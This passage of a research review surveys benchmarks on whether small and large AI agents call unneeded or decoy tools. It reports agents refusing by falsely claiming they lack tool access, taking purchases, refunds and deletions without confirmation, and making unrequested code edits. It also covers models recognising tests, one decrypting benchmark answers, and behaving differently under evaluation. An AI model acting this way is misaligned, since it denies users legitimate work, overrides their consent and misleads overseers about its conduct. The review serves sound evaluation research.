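After a run, a program replays the recorded calls on a fresh copy of the office. The agent passes only if the office ends up in the required state with nothing else changed, and the final answer contains the required facts. The agent must also follow three safety rules: get the user's confirmation for every destructive action, read each record before changing it, and never repeat a write that has a new effect each time. No language model judges the result. This standard is stricter than the one in the refund example, where an agent could refund the customer without first getting confirmation. One weakness is that the simulated user agrees to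 every proposal it recognizes, even one to answer the wrong email.

### A 4B model before training

Untrained Qwen3 4B solved 50.6% of 498 ordinary tasks when it made one call per turn, and 52.6% when it could chain several calls in one turn. The reference plan needs about 2.1 calls on average. The model exceeded that by only 0.12 calls with one call per turn and 0.24 with chaining.

These averages can't show that the model rarely made unnecessary calls, because they cover every task, including the failures, and extra calls in one run appear to cancel missing calls in another. With one call per turn, the model made 2.23 calls per task and the reference plan contained 2.11, which gives exactly the published difference of 0.12. The model made about the right number of calls in total, but they were often the wrong calls or in the wrong order.

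Some of the failures came from acting too soon. The model took 94 destructive actions without confirmation when it could chain calls. It usually asked before deleting something but rarely before sending an email. It also changed something unrelated in about 51 tasks. These faults would explain at most 145 of the 236 failures, and the paper doesn't break down the rest.

Kovalenko and Redchych then fine-tuned the model on correct runs of the same kinds of task, mixed with public examples of tool use. It solved 99.4% of the ordinary tasks with no excess calls on average and 60% less output text.

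### Six distractors and eight new kinds of task

A harder set of 775 tasks adds eight kinds of task that the model never saw in training and six distractor tools from unrelated domains. Two of these tools can make changes. Success on this set rose from 52% to 81% after fine-tuning, but almost all the gain came from the kinds of task the model had trained on.

| Tasks | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
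|---|---|---|
| All 775 | 51.7% | 81.2% |
| Nine familiar kinds, average | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| Eight new kinds, average | 57.3% | 58.1% |
| New: cancel an event, "no need to ask" | 31.9% | 95.7% |
| New: act on an event that doesn't exist | 100.0% | 72.3% |
| New: reply to someone who never wrote | 74.5% | 38.3% |
| New: choose between two contacts with the same first name | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| New: write a text that needs no tool | 100.0% | 100.0% |

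The fine-tuned model solved every familiar task with the six distractors present. The untrained model averaged 46.3% on the familiar kinds of task with distractors and 52.6% on the ordinary set without them. The distractors may have had a small effect, but the two sets contain different tasks. Distractors from unrelated domains are easy to recognize as irrelevant, and the paper doesn't report how often any model called one.

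The model was quicker to act after fine-tuning, which helped when the user had already given permission but hurt when it should have stopped. When asked to reply to a person who had never written, it replied to someone else in 29 of 47 tasks. When asked to schedule a meeting with one of two people who shared a first name, it invited the wrong one in 22 of 45 tasks. An agent can make mistakes like these while calling the right tools the right number of times.

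A third set of tasks takes place in an online shop whose 17 tools never appeared in training. Before fine-tuning, the model made 0.86 more calls than the plan. Fine-tuning cut this excess to 0.46 and raised success from 74% to 79%, but purchases, cancellations and refunds made without confirmation rose from 7 to 37 in 547 tasks. Fine-tuned versions of the model also skipped a required lookup before changing a delivery address, and success on such tasks fell from 88% to between 38% and 45%.

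### How refusal examples spoiled a good caller

The same fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy from 88.0% to 31.4% on the BFCL prompts that the benchmark's authors wrote. The fine-tuned model answered 374 of 400 simple Python prompts without calling a tool, although before fine-tuning it had made a call on all 400. In 255 of those 374 answers, it wrote that it had no access to the tool it had been given.

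Kovalenko and Redchych traced the problem to the public training data. Of the 15,001 public examples, 1,751 contained stock refusals, such as a statement that the assistant lacked a suitable tool. EffectWorld's tasks had not revealed the damage, because it was clear in each one whether a tool was needed.

They tried four other sets of training data. The table shows how each affected correct calls on BFCL, irrelevance detection, and the purchases, cancellations and refunds made in the shop without confirmation.

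| Version of Qwen3 4B | Correct calls | Declined when no tool fit | Unconfirmed actions in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 88.0% | 88.8% | 7 |
| Trained with the refusals | 31.4% | 95.8% | 37 |
| Refusals filtered out | 84.8% | 75.0% | 24 |
| Filtered, with effect labels shown and some tools renamed | 85.5% | 75.0% | 19 |
| Filtered, with missing-tool examples added | 87.0% | 75.0% | 42 |
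| Filtered, with near-miss examples added | 86.7% | 89.6% | 64 |

Filtering out the refusals restored most of the model's ability to call tools, but it also removed the examples that had trained it to decline. For example, when asked for an external rate of return, the model trained on the filtered data called a tool that calculates the internal rate.

Near-miss examples helped with irrelevance detection, but adding tasks in which the needed tool was missing didn't. To make the near-miss examples, the researchers took a request that needed a tool, removed its tools, and offered one to three others on the same topic. They kept 1,500 cases that the untrained model had correctly declined. After training that included these cases, the model declined about as often as it had before any training.

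The gain came with a drop in overall success in the shop, from 82.6% to 73.9%. Success at refunding delivered orders fell from 86% to 5% because the model now issued refunds without asking first. The near-miss examples had taught it to tell suitable tools from unsuitable ones, and the researchers suggest that this led it to skip confirmation once it had found a suitable tool. Showing the model the effect labels and renaming some of the training tools reduced unconfirmed actions only from 24 to 19, which could be chance.

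Training the model to avoid bad steps didn't work either. The researchers continued training the filtered version on pairs of good and bad next steps, with the bad steps including calls the deletion test had shown to be unnecessary. Compared with the same amount of extra training on good examples alone, three methods of using the pairs lowered success in the shop by 12 to 21 points. One of them cut success at adding several items to a cart from 96% to 30%. The pairs had penalized handling items one at a time when a single call could do the job, and the model seems to have generalized beyond those cases.

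### Similar sizes, different failures

The other three small models in the study had much more trouble than Qwen3 4B before training, and each for its own reasons.

Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, made only 0.15 to 0.34 calls per task in EffectWorld. BFCL's official software couldn't find a valid call in any of its answers, so it scored 0% on every prompt that needed a call and a meaningless 100% on irrelevance detection. Most of its answers were prose, often with the call written out as a block of Python. When the researchers accepted calls in any readable format, its accuracy on the authors' prompts rose only to 24.7%. Bad formatting was part of the problem, but the model also left out calls and wrote one where the task needed several.

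Falcon3 3B did the opposite, making 1.75 more calls per task than the plan on the ordinary tasks and declining only about 35% of BFCL's irrelevance items. It still solved only 3.8% of the ordinary tasks.

Qwen3 1.7B scored 84.2% on single calls in BFCL with the paper's prompts, nearly as high as the 4B model. In EffectWorld it solved 25.3% of the ordinary tasks, about half as many as the 4B model, and averaged 0.44 tool errors per task. A model can evidently write good individual calls and still combine them poorly.

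The same training, with the refusals filtered out, helped all four.

| Model | Ordinary tasks, before and after | With distractors and new kinds of task | Unfamiliar shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 25.3% → 99.0% | 20.4% → 75.1% | 12.6% → 53.6% |
| Falcon3 3B | 3.8% → 99.0% | 12.7% → 64.8% | 8.2% → 35.4% |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 11.2% → 68.9% | 20.0% → 52.0% | 13.9% → 39.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.6% → 99.2% | 51.7% → 81.5% | 74.4% → 82.6% |

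Training removed almost all of the differences on familiar tasks, except for Phi-4-mini, but they remained large in the shop. Training also had a worse side effect on the smaller Qwen model, whose irrelevance detection fell from 81.2% to 35.4%, while the 4B model's fell from 88.8% to 75.0%.

Small changes to the training data could switch a model from making many tool calls to making almost none. After the filtered training, Falcon3 made 6.20 calls per task in the shop. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the EffectWorld training tasks with ones where the needed tool was missing, it made 0.01 calls per task, and its success rate in the shop fell from 35.4% to 17.4%. The rate probably didn't fall further because in some tasks the right outcome is that nothing happens.

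### A ladder of eight tools

In *AgentFloor*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) compared many more models on simpler tools. They ran GPT-5 and 16 open-weight models, from 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, on 30 tasks in six tiers of difficulty. Every task comes with the same eight tools, which search and look up records, read attributes, list options, check constraints, compare records, do calculations and submit a decision.

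The table shows the share of runs that passed, for eight small models and some larger ones.

| Model | No tool | One tool | Two in sequence | Branching | Combining sources | Long plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 80% | 44% | 39% | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 76% | 69% | 40% | 9% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 44% | 68% | 80% | 40% | 32% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 72% | 88% | 56% | 16% | 20% | 4% |
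| Gemma 4 E4B (4B) | 68% | 96% | 76% | 32% | 4% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 92% | 76% | 72% | 20% | 36% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 75% | 84% | 84% | 56% | 16% | 16% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80% | 76% | 64% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 24% | 28% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100% | 96% | 72% | 59% | 32% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 96% | 72% | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 98% | 82% | 51% | 42% | 10% |

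The one-tool tier resembles a simple distractor test, because each task needs only one of the eight available tools. The agent gets only two steps, which leaves little room for a wasted call. Several models of 3 to 8 billion parameters passed more than 80% of the time, so they could usually find the right tool. Their results fell sharply when the next step depended on what an earlier call had returned.

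The no-tool tier is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether models can see the eight tools there. If they can't, the tier doesn't test whether models avoid unnecessary calls, and a pass shows only that they can follow instructions.

Each open-weight model made 125 runs per tier, covering five tasks in five wordings, with each prompt repeated five times and the model's randomness turned off. Most of the scores are exact multiples of 4%, as they would be if every repeat gave the same result. The real sample is therefore closer to 25 prompts than 125, which makes the scores less precise than they look. The five tasks also may not represent other work.

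### Why a run failed, and which label it gets

Karmakar and Chatterjee sort each failed run into the first class that fits, in this order:

1. The model called a tool that doesn't exist.
2. It wrote a malformed call.
3. It used up its steps.
4. It quit after at least two successful calls (early resignation).
5. It made at most one call (no engagement).
6. It used the wrong tool.
7. It finished only part of the task.
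8. Something else went wrong.

Full breakdowns are available only for GPT-5 and Gemma 4 26B on the long-plan tier, and neither is a small model. GPT-5 quit early in 39% of its runs and barely engaged in another 24%. Gemma failed every run. It ran out of steps in 41%, called nonexistent tools in 36% and quit early in 23%. The two models had almost the same overall pass rate, about 60%, but on the hardest tasks GPT-5 tended to stop too soon, while Gemma tended to continue without making progress.

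Almost no runs in these breakdowns have the wrong-tool label, but that doesn't show that the models chose well. Because of the order of the classes, an agent that picked the wrong tool and then gave up counts as having given up.

The clearest evidence that small models stop early comes from one purchasing task. Ministral 3 8B made the right calls but wrote its decision as text instead of submitting it with the required tool, submit_decision. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to call that tool, the model went from passing 0 of 5 runs to all 5. The same instruction didn't help the four other models they tried, which failed before they had a decision to submit.

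All four models tested did worse with a longer prompt that told them to plan, then act, then submit. Ministral 3 8B fell by 33 points overall and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B by 14. Ministral followed the instruction not to call tools while planning, but then often wrote an answer without calling any. Small models often skipped needed calls when prompts merely asked them to use tools sparingly, and this longer prompt unintentionally had the same effect.

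### Choosing exactly the right set

*Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* isolates the choice of tools by not running them. Zhou and colleagues had models split each request into steps, then pick one tool per step from up to 15 candidates found by a keyword search. The test had 2,124 requests and 1,419 tools to search, and a model succeeded on a request only if its final set of tools exactly matched the reference set.

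Untrained Qwen3 8B succeeded 20.5% of the time. Supervised training on written examples raised this to 36.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 41.5%. The trained 1.7B and 4B models reached 37.6% and 40.3%. The trained 8B model therefore scored only about four points higher than the trained 1.7B model, despite having almost five times as many parameters.

The researchers also tested the models on tools that were mostly or entirely new to them. ToolBench G2 has 11,474 tools, about 9% of which also appear in the training collection. TaskBench covers other domains, with 23 to 40 tools in each of its three parts.

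| Model | ToolBench G2, untrained | ToolBench G2, trained | TaskBench, untrained | TaskBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.9% | 23.7% | 5.8% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.4% | 23.5% | 45.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.2% | 25.8% | 55.3% | 72.8% |

Model size made a big difference before training and a much smaller one after. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the trained models reasoned briefly before each choice and the untrained ones had reasoning turned off. The researchers turned it off because the untrained models often used up their output limit on reasoning before choosing anything.

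The workflow affected scores even for a very large model. Llama 4 Maverick, which has 402 billion parameters, scored 10.1% in the workflow designed for the small models and 30.6% in one that let it search and reason more freely. Comparing it with trained Qwen3 1.7B only in the first workflow would greatly overstate the small model's advantage. On TaskBench, Maverick scored 80.6% in its best workflow, higher than every trained small model.

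Exact-set scores don't show whether small models tend to select too many tools or too few, and here unreadable answers also count as failures.

### What size explains

The effect of size is easiest to see within a family of models. In *AgentFloor*, Qwen3's score on one-tool tasks rose from 44% at 0.6 billion parameters to 69% at 1.7 billion, 76% at 8 billion and 96% at 32 billion. But a larger model can also do worse, as when Ministral 3 fell from 84% at 8 billion to 24% at 14 billion. A newer generation of models can matter more than a modest increase in size. Qwen3.5 2B scored twice as high as Qwen3 1.7B on tasks with two tools in sequence.

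Size seems to matter even less when models decide whether to call a tool at all. In *When2Call*, Ross and colleagues had models choose between calling a tool, asking for missing information, saying they couldn't help, and answering directly. The questions needed current data or a database, so a direct answer was always made up. Qwen2.5 scored 48.9% with 3 billion parameters, 50.9% with 7 billion and 49.2% with 72 billion. Three Llama models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters also scored within a few points of each other.

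When the test offered no tools, the Llama models still chose a tool call in 52% to 67% of cases, compared with 21% to 23% for the Qwen models. The gap between the two families was even larger on ToolFailBench.

Training changed the results far more than size did. Ross and colleagues trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on pairs of good and bad choices, and compared them with versions that had only ordinary tool-calling training. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 69.1% for the 4B model and from 49.1% to 70.0% for the 8B model. Irrelevance detection on BFCL rose from 41.1% to 77.4% for the 4B model and from 36.3% to 78.1% for the 8B model. On requests that needed a call, the 4B model lost 3.9 points and the 8B model lost none, so a small model can learn to decline calls without getting much worse at making them.

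Larger models may still be better at declining to call tools, according to a small comparison. In *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) used their AuditKIT software to test Qwen2.5 7B and 14B on BFCL. The two models did almost equally well on requests that needed a tool. Both got all calls exactly right on 98% of the simplest requests, and they did so on 80% and 81% of the most complex. When no available tool was relevant, the 7B model correctly made no call 59% of the time and the 14B model 71%. Each figure is based on only 100 questions and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference could be chance.

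### Repeating a call that has just failed

When a call fails, the harness usually adds the call and its error message to the conversation, and the model tries again. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that this record can make a very small model more likely to repeat the mistake. He tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on simulated office tools. For each task, he compared the probability of the failed call with the probabilities of the correct call and two other wrong calls. On average, the failed call's share rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the record was added.

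To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the call had been recorded. Most of the increase remained. About 83% of the increase came from the presence of the call's text in the conversation, which the models tended to copy. The error message did little to counteract that.

The tendency to repeat a failed call varied by model family. When each model wrote its most likely next call, the three SmolLM2 models repeated the failed call exactly in 27% to 43% of cases, while the other three models did so in 3% or fewer. Qwen3 0.6B never repeated it, although it is smaller than SmolLM2 1.7B, the largest model tested.

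Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks with several versions of the harness.

| What the harness does after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the call and the error | 42% | 31% |
| Does the same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaces the call with a description of the error | 33% | 16% |
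| Deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% |
| Shows the call and the error, but blocks the model from writing that call again | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failed step led to the most repetition, because the model then received the same conversation as before and always produced its most likely output, which was the same call. With some randomness, it might have produced something else. Blocking the call nearly eliminated repetition but didn't increase the number of tasks the model solved. The model had other problems, such as writing prose in place of a call in 18% of its actions. Only the instruction seems to have helped the model complete more tasks, though the gain was just four tasks.

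The same model repeated between 8% and 80% of its failed calls depending on the harness, so a tester who only counted needless repeats would wrongly blame the model for all of them. A distractor-tool test of small models should use the same harness for every model and report how the harness handles errors.

### How little of this tests distractors directly

Each of these studies covers only part of what a distractor-tool test needs. The table includes only models with up to about 10 billion parameters.

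| Study | Small models | Unneeded tools | What the results leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovalenko and Redchych, harder set | 4 | Six distractors from unrelated domains, plus unused office tools | How often the models called them |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee | 10 | Up to seven of the eight tools in tasks that need one | Counts of unneeded calls, and full failure breakdowns for small models |
| Zhou and colleagues | 3 | Most of the 15 candidates at each step | Whether errors were missing or extra tools |
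| Gumaan, free-running test | 1 | Most of the 12 tools | How many calls went to tools the task didn't need |

*CARE-PO* and TOOLMATH fill some of the gaps, but *CARE-PO* used only four tools, and small models could often solve TOOLMATH's problems without the right tools.

A better test would run small models with and without plausible distractors, and count missing and unnecessary calls separately. The tasks would have to be easy enough that the models finish most of them when there are no distractors. If a model fails half its tasks with only the tools it needs, as Qwen3 4B might well do in EffectWorld, its other mistakes could hide most of the harm that distractors cause.

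## What a good score does and does not show

Suppose the refund agent makes its three calls in every test run and never touches the other four tools. The shop may conclude that the agent will keep to its task with real customers. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The distractors were unneeded on every valid route to a refund.
2. The agent ignored them because it judged them unneeded. It could have called them, and the harness didn't discard any attempts.
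3. The behavior carries over from short tasks with simulated tools to long tasks with real ones.
4. The agent doesn't act differently because it recognizes a test.

A tester can check the first two with extra runs of the same task. The other two are harder to check, and few researchers have tried to do so for unneeded tools.

### Whether the distractors were really unneeded

Designers can review their distractors before a test, but extra runs may reveal ways to complete the task that they didn't think of. The simplest extra run gives the agent only the essential tools. If the agent completes the refund, at least one way of doing it needs no distractor.

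A distractor might be able to replace an essential tool. The tester can check this by removing one essential tool at a time and leaving the distractors in. Suppose update_address returns the customer's whole record, including the payment number. An agent without get_order could save the customer's existing address again, read the payment number from the result and make the refund. The tester would then have to change what update_address returns or accept this route as valid.

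A run with only the distractors should end without a refund. If an agent completes a task with only the distractors, either they can do the job or the model didn't need tools, and a run with no tools shows which. These runs can't prove that a task is impossible without the needed tools, because a stronger model may find a way that a weaker model missed.

### Tools planted to be wrong

*Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) describes canary tools, which serve only as bait. They are altered copies of 12 simulated tools for weather, mathematics, files, search and databases, and each copy has one of six flaws.

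| Type | What is wrong with the tool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic decoy | Returns old, cached data | find_online, a copy of web_search |
| Parameter trap | Requires a key that the agent doesn't have | get_weather_v2 |
| Capability mirage | Boasts of powers that the task doesn't need | advanced_convert_units |
| Prerequisite blindness | Needs a login that its description doesn't mention | private_read_file |
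| Temporal decoy | Carries an outdated date or version | news_search_2023 |
| Granularity trap | Handles only one fixed case | get_forecast_mumbai |

Eight models attempted 120 tasks with no canaries, with canary types picked to suit each task, and with all six canary types. The researchers ran each combination three times, changing the order of the tools each time, for 8,640 runs in total. A language model from another company judged whether each run had succeeded. The canary figures in the table are the average share of an agent's calls that went to canaries.

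| Model | Canary calls, picked types | Tasks completed | Canary calls, all six types | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.0% | 77% | 0.4% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.4% | 84% | 1.8% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.1% | 63% | 1.3% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 61% | 7.7% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 64% | 11.8% | 66% |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.1% | 45% | 71.5% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 61% | 24.4% | 63% |
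| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 23% | 16.7% | 4% |

More capable models generally called fewer canary tools, but GPT-4.1 did about as badly as Qwen3 8B. Adding more types of canary usually helped the larger models. The researchers suggest that the extra competition made these models read the tool descriptions more carefully.

Runs with a higher share of canary calls were less likely to succeed, with a rank correlation of −0.34. This doesn't show that canaries caused the failures, since a weak model may both call canaries and fail for other reasons. Comparing runs with and without canaries gives better evidence of their effect. With the picked types, the task completion rate was 11 percentage points lower for GPT-5.2 and 10 points lower for Llama than without canaries. With all six types, it was 48 points lower for Qwen3 8B. Neither Claude model's rate changed significantly. Agents that called a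 canary and then switched to a correct tool succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 16% for those that didn't switch.

Calling some of the canaries is hard to count as a mistake. The six larger models called capability mirages in 21.6% of the tasks that included one, more than twice the rate for any other type. GPT-4.1, asked to convert 5 miles to kilometers, called advanced_convert_units, which was described as having "research-grade accuracy". The task didn't need such accuracy, but nothing in the description suggested that the tool couldn't convert miles. Opus 4.8 was also marked down for calling get_forecast_mumbai when the user wanted a forecast for Mumbai. If the description of private_read_file omits that the tool needs a login, an agent can only guess that it does.

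Because each canary imitates a tool that the agent might need, these rates are also weak evidence of how often agents would call ordinary spare tools such as list_products.

### Reasons for not calling a tool

Llama's results show how a canary rate can mislead. With all six canary types present, its share of canary calls fell by more than half, to below GPT-4.1's, but it had almost stopped calling tools and completed 4% of the tasks.

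An agent can also look disciplined because its calls never reach the tools. If a harness silently drops a badly formatted cancel_order call, the trajectory looks clean even though the agent tried to cancel the order. Phi-4-mini got full marks for irrelevance detection when BFCL's software couldn't read any of its calls. Karmakar and Chatterjee avoided the most obvious cases by excluding models without native tool calling from *AgentFloor*, but a harness that is poorly adapted to a test can lower capable agents' scores too. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the same harness scored 73.4% when researchers had fully adapted it to the benchmark and 19.1% when they had minimally adapted it.

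Testers should keep the model's raw output. They should also record why each run ended, because an agent that runs out of steps early has had fewer chances to call a distractor. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) does this for failed runs that hit a limit in the harness.

The most informative control is a second task in which a former distractor becomes essential. The shop could give the agent the same seven tools and the same harness, but have the customer ask it to stop an order from going out, which requires cancel_order. If the agent calls cancel_order here but not in the refund task, it can evidently use the tool and tell when it is needed. If it never calls cancel_order, its clean record on refunds is little evidence that it can tell when the tool is needed. The tester should repeat this for each distractor, since an agent may be able to use only some of them.

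*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) uses a related design. Several tools can do the same job, and the set of reliable ones changes without warning partway through some sessions. Each of these sessions has a matching session without a change, so the researchers can separate a response to the change from ordinary drift.

### Order, names and luck

An agent may also avoid a distractor because of its place in the list. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) includes a task in which the candidate tools differed only in name, and models from four developers chose the first one in 79% to 96% of trials. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that two small OpenAI models strongly preferred the first of two identical listings, but one favored the second after the researchers changed the descriptions.

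Order seems to matter less when the tools do clearly different things. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tried five orderings of 15 tools and found no consistent preference for either end of the list. So the position of list_products may make little difference to the refund agent, but the position of a near-duplicate such as find_order could determine which tool it calls. Shuffling the tools for every run takes almost no effort and keeps any one order from skewing the score in either case.

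Renaming the tools checks whether the agent relies on names it has seen before. If the tester renames issue_refund to return_payment and keeps the description, an agent that understands the tools should do equally well. Although *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* suggests that names rarely decide the choice (only 6 of its 29 estimates of their effect were clearly different from zero), a model may have learned a public benchmark's tools in training. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes a small model whose only three well-formed outputs in one test were exact copies of training examples.

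The tester also needs enough runs. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks that users delegate to agents, repeated runs of the same model, harness and task had different outcomes in 21.7% of comparisons. Changing the harness raised this only to 24.7%.

Even a perfect record leaves room for a fairly high error rate. If an agent calls no distractors in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of runs with a distractor call, *p*, comes from:

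(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For 30 clean runs, the limit is 9.5%, so a shop that handles 1,000 refunds a day could still see 95 runs a day with a stray call. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean runs. The limit applies only if the test tasks resemble the shop's real ones, so 300 different refund requests are better evidence than one request repeated 300 times.

### From short tests to long work

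The refund takes three calls, while a coding agent may take hundreds of steps. Suppose an agent has a 0.2% chance of making a stray call at each step. It would make at least one stray call in about 0.6% of three-step tasks and about 63% of 500-step tasks.

An agent may also become more likely to call an unneeded tool as a task goes on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it behaved in ways that earlier evaluations had missed. The company now recommends that evaluations reflect the length of the tasks a model does in real use.

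The harness can also change an agent's behavior. On one task in *MultiVerse*, GPT-5.6 Sol needed information that only the user had. It asked the user when run in a bare harness, but in the OpenClaw harness it made 151 to 159 tool calls looking for the information elsewhere. The researchers think OpenClaw's instructions about searching may contribute to its high call counts. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses and found that the choice changed most models' overall scores by 5 to 9.5 points, and one Qwen model's by 39.2. A shop should therefore test the agent in the harness it will use.

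Real toolsets can also change after the test, especially if the agent draws on a public registry where anyone can publish a tool. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) simulated such a registry for models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. In each round, a language model added five tools that did nothing, gave them labels such as "v2" or "[official]", and adapted them to the agent's previous choice. In the main experiment, the agent's chance of getting through ten rounds without a bad choice was at most 20%, with 95% confidence.

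This result is less bad than it looks because a single mistake in ten rounds failed the whole trial. If the rounds were independent, an agent that chose correctly in 85% of them would pass only about 20% of trials. The added tools were also meant to mislead, unlike the unneeded tools in a shop's own system. Still, the result shows that a good score on a fixed toolset may not hold once outsiders can add tools.

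### Coding agents and old notes

Google has published field data on a related kind of distraction. Programmers often leave TODO comments in their code that give the number of a bug to fix, and many of these comments remain long after the bug is gone. In *Agent Distraction*, Saccone and Garikapati (2026) used records from thousands of engineers to see what coding agents did when they came across such comments.

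Agents saw at least one of these notes in 13% of the millions of sessions in which they read files. They acted on the note in 6% of encounters. In 83% of the sessions where they acted, the developer hadn't asked about the bug. If each session with a note had one encounter, agents acted on a note without being asked about the bug in about 0.6% of all file-reading sessions.

In 41% of the unprompted detours, the bug was already fixed or obsolete. In 57%, it was still open, and the agent took on work that nobody had requested. In most of those cases the agent only looked things up, but in 39% of them, or about a fifth of all unprompted detours, it edited code. In one session, an agent changed the code for a model downloader, and when the developer objected, it admitted that it had gone beyond its task.

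Sessions with a detour had 70% more steps, used 77% more tokens and kept the developer waiting 105% longer. These figures adjust for the developer, the type of task, the complexity of the code and several other factors. They could still overstate the effect of detours if agents tend to follow old notes when they are already stuck. Some detours may also have been useful, since an open bug can explain the problem the developer asked about.

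Google's data differ from a distractor-tool test in two main ways. First, they include no matching sessions with the notes removed, so the comparison is less controlled. Second, the temptation comes from text in a file the agent had good reason to read, and the agent then uses ordinary tools, such as code search, for the wrong purpose. A tester who checked only which tools the agent called might miss this, so an agent could ignore every distractor tool and still be drawn off task by something it reads.

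A tester could add this kind of distraction to the refund task by having get_order return an old staff note, such as "TODO: check shipping rates for this customer." The tester could then run the task without the note to see whether the note caused any extra calls.

### Whether the agent recognizes the test

An agent that suspects it is being tested might be more careful than usual, or it might stop before finishing the work. In early runs of Anand and Chattaraj's canary study, the tools returned obvious placeholder data. The stronger models noticed that the results were artificial and stopped, which lowered both their canary rates and their completion rates. The researchers then switched to realistic data.

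Models can often tell simulations from real use when asked to. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, showed models pairs of records, one from a simulated safety test and one from real use. The models ranked the simulated record as more realistic in only 1% to 14% of pairs, while random guessing would give 50%. On coding tasks, placing the model in a real coding agent's harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 9% to 21%, but the other four models stayed at 3% or below.

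Agents can also recognize tests on their own, including tests unrelated to safety. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers.

It is less clear how much models change their behavior when they recognize an evaluation. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models on long tasks in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. The agents had to respond properly to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if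 the description was wrong.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment with newer models that may only appear to contradict this. peralice gave models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Adding a line that called the task part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so it may have worked in the same way as Hsu and Arnesen's descriptions. peralice calls the result very tentative.

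Other studies compare runs in which a model voices suspicion of a test with runs in which it doesn't. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it voiced suspicion and 39% of the others. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents that deceived others made false claims equally often whether or not they voiced suspicion. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the situations that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) discusses a further problem, which is that a model can also recognize a test without mentioning it.

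None of these studies counted calls to unneeded tools, so we don't know whether recognition makes distractor-tool scores look too good or too bad. Hsu and Arnesen's result suggests that testers should leave out an instruction to call only the needed tools unless the deployed agent will also have it, because that instruction comes close to naming the objective.

To check whether awareness of being tested changes the agent's behavior, the tester can run the same tasks with three prompts: the ordinary one, one that adds that this is a test, and one that adds that the test counts unneeded calls. If the agent makes stray calls at a lower rate with either of the last two, it can evidently be more careful than it was with the ordinary prompt. An unchanged rate is only partly reassuring, since the agent may have recognized the test from the start. It is better to compare the test results with records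 of the agent's real work, using the same tools, harness and rules for labeling calls.
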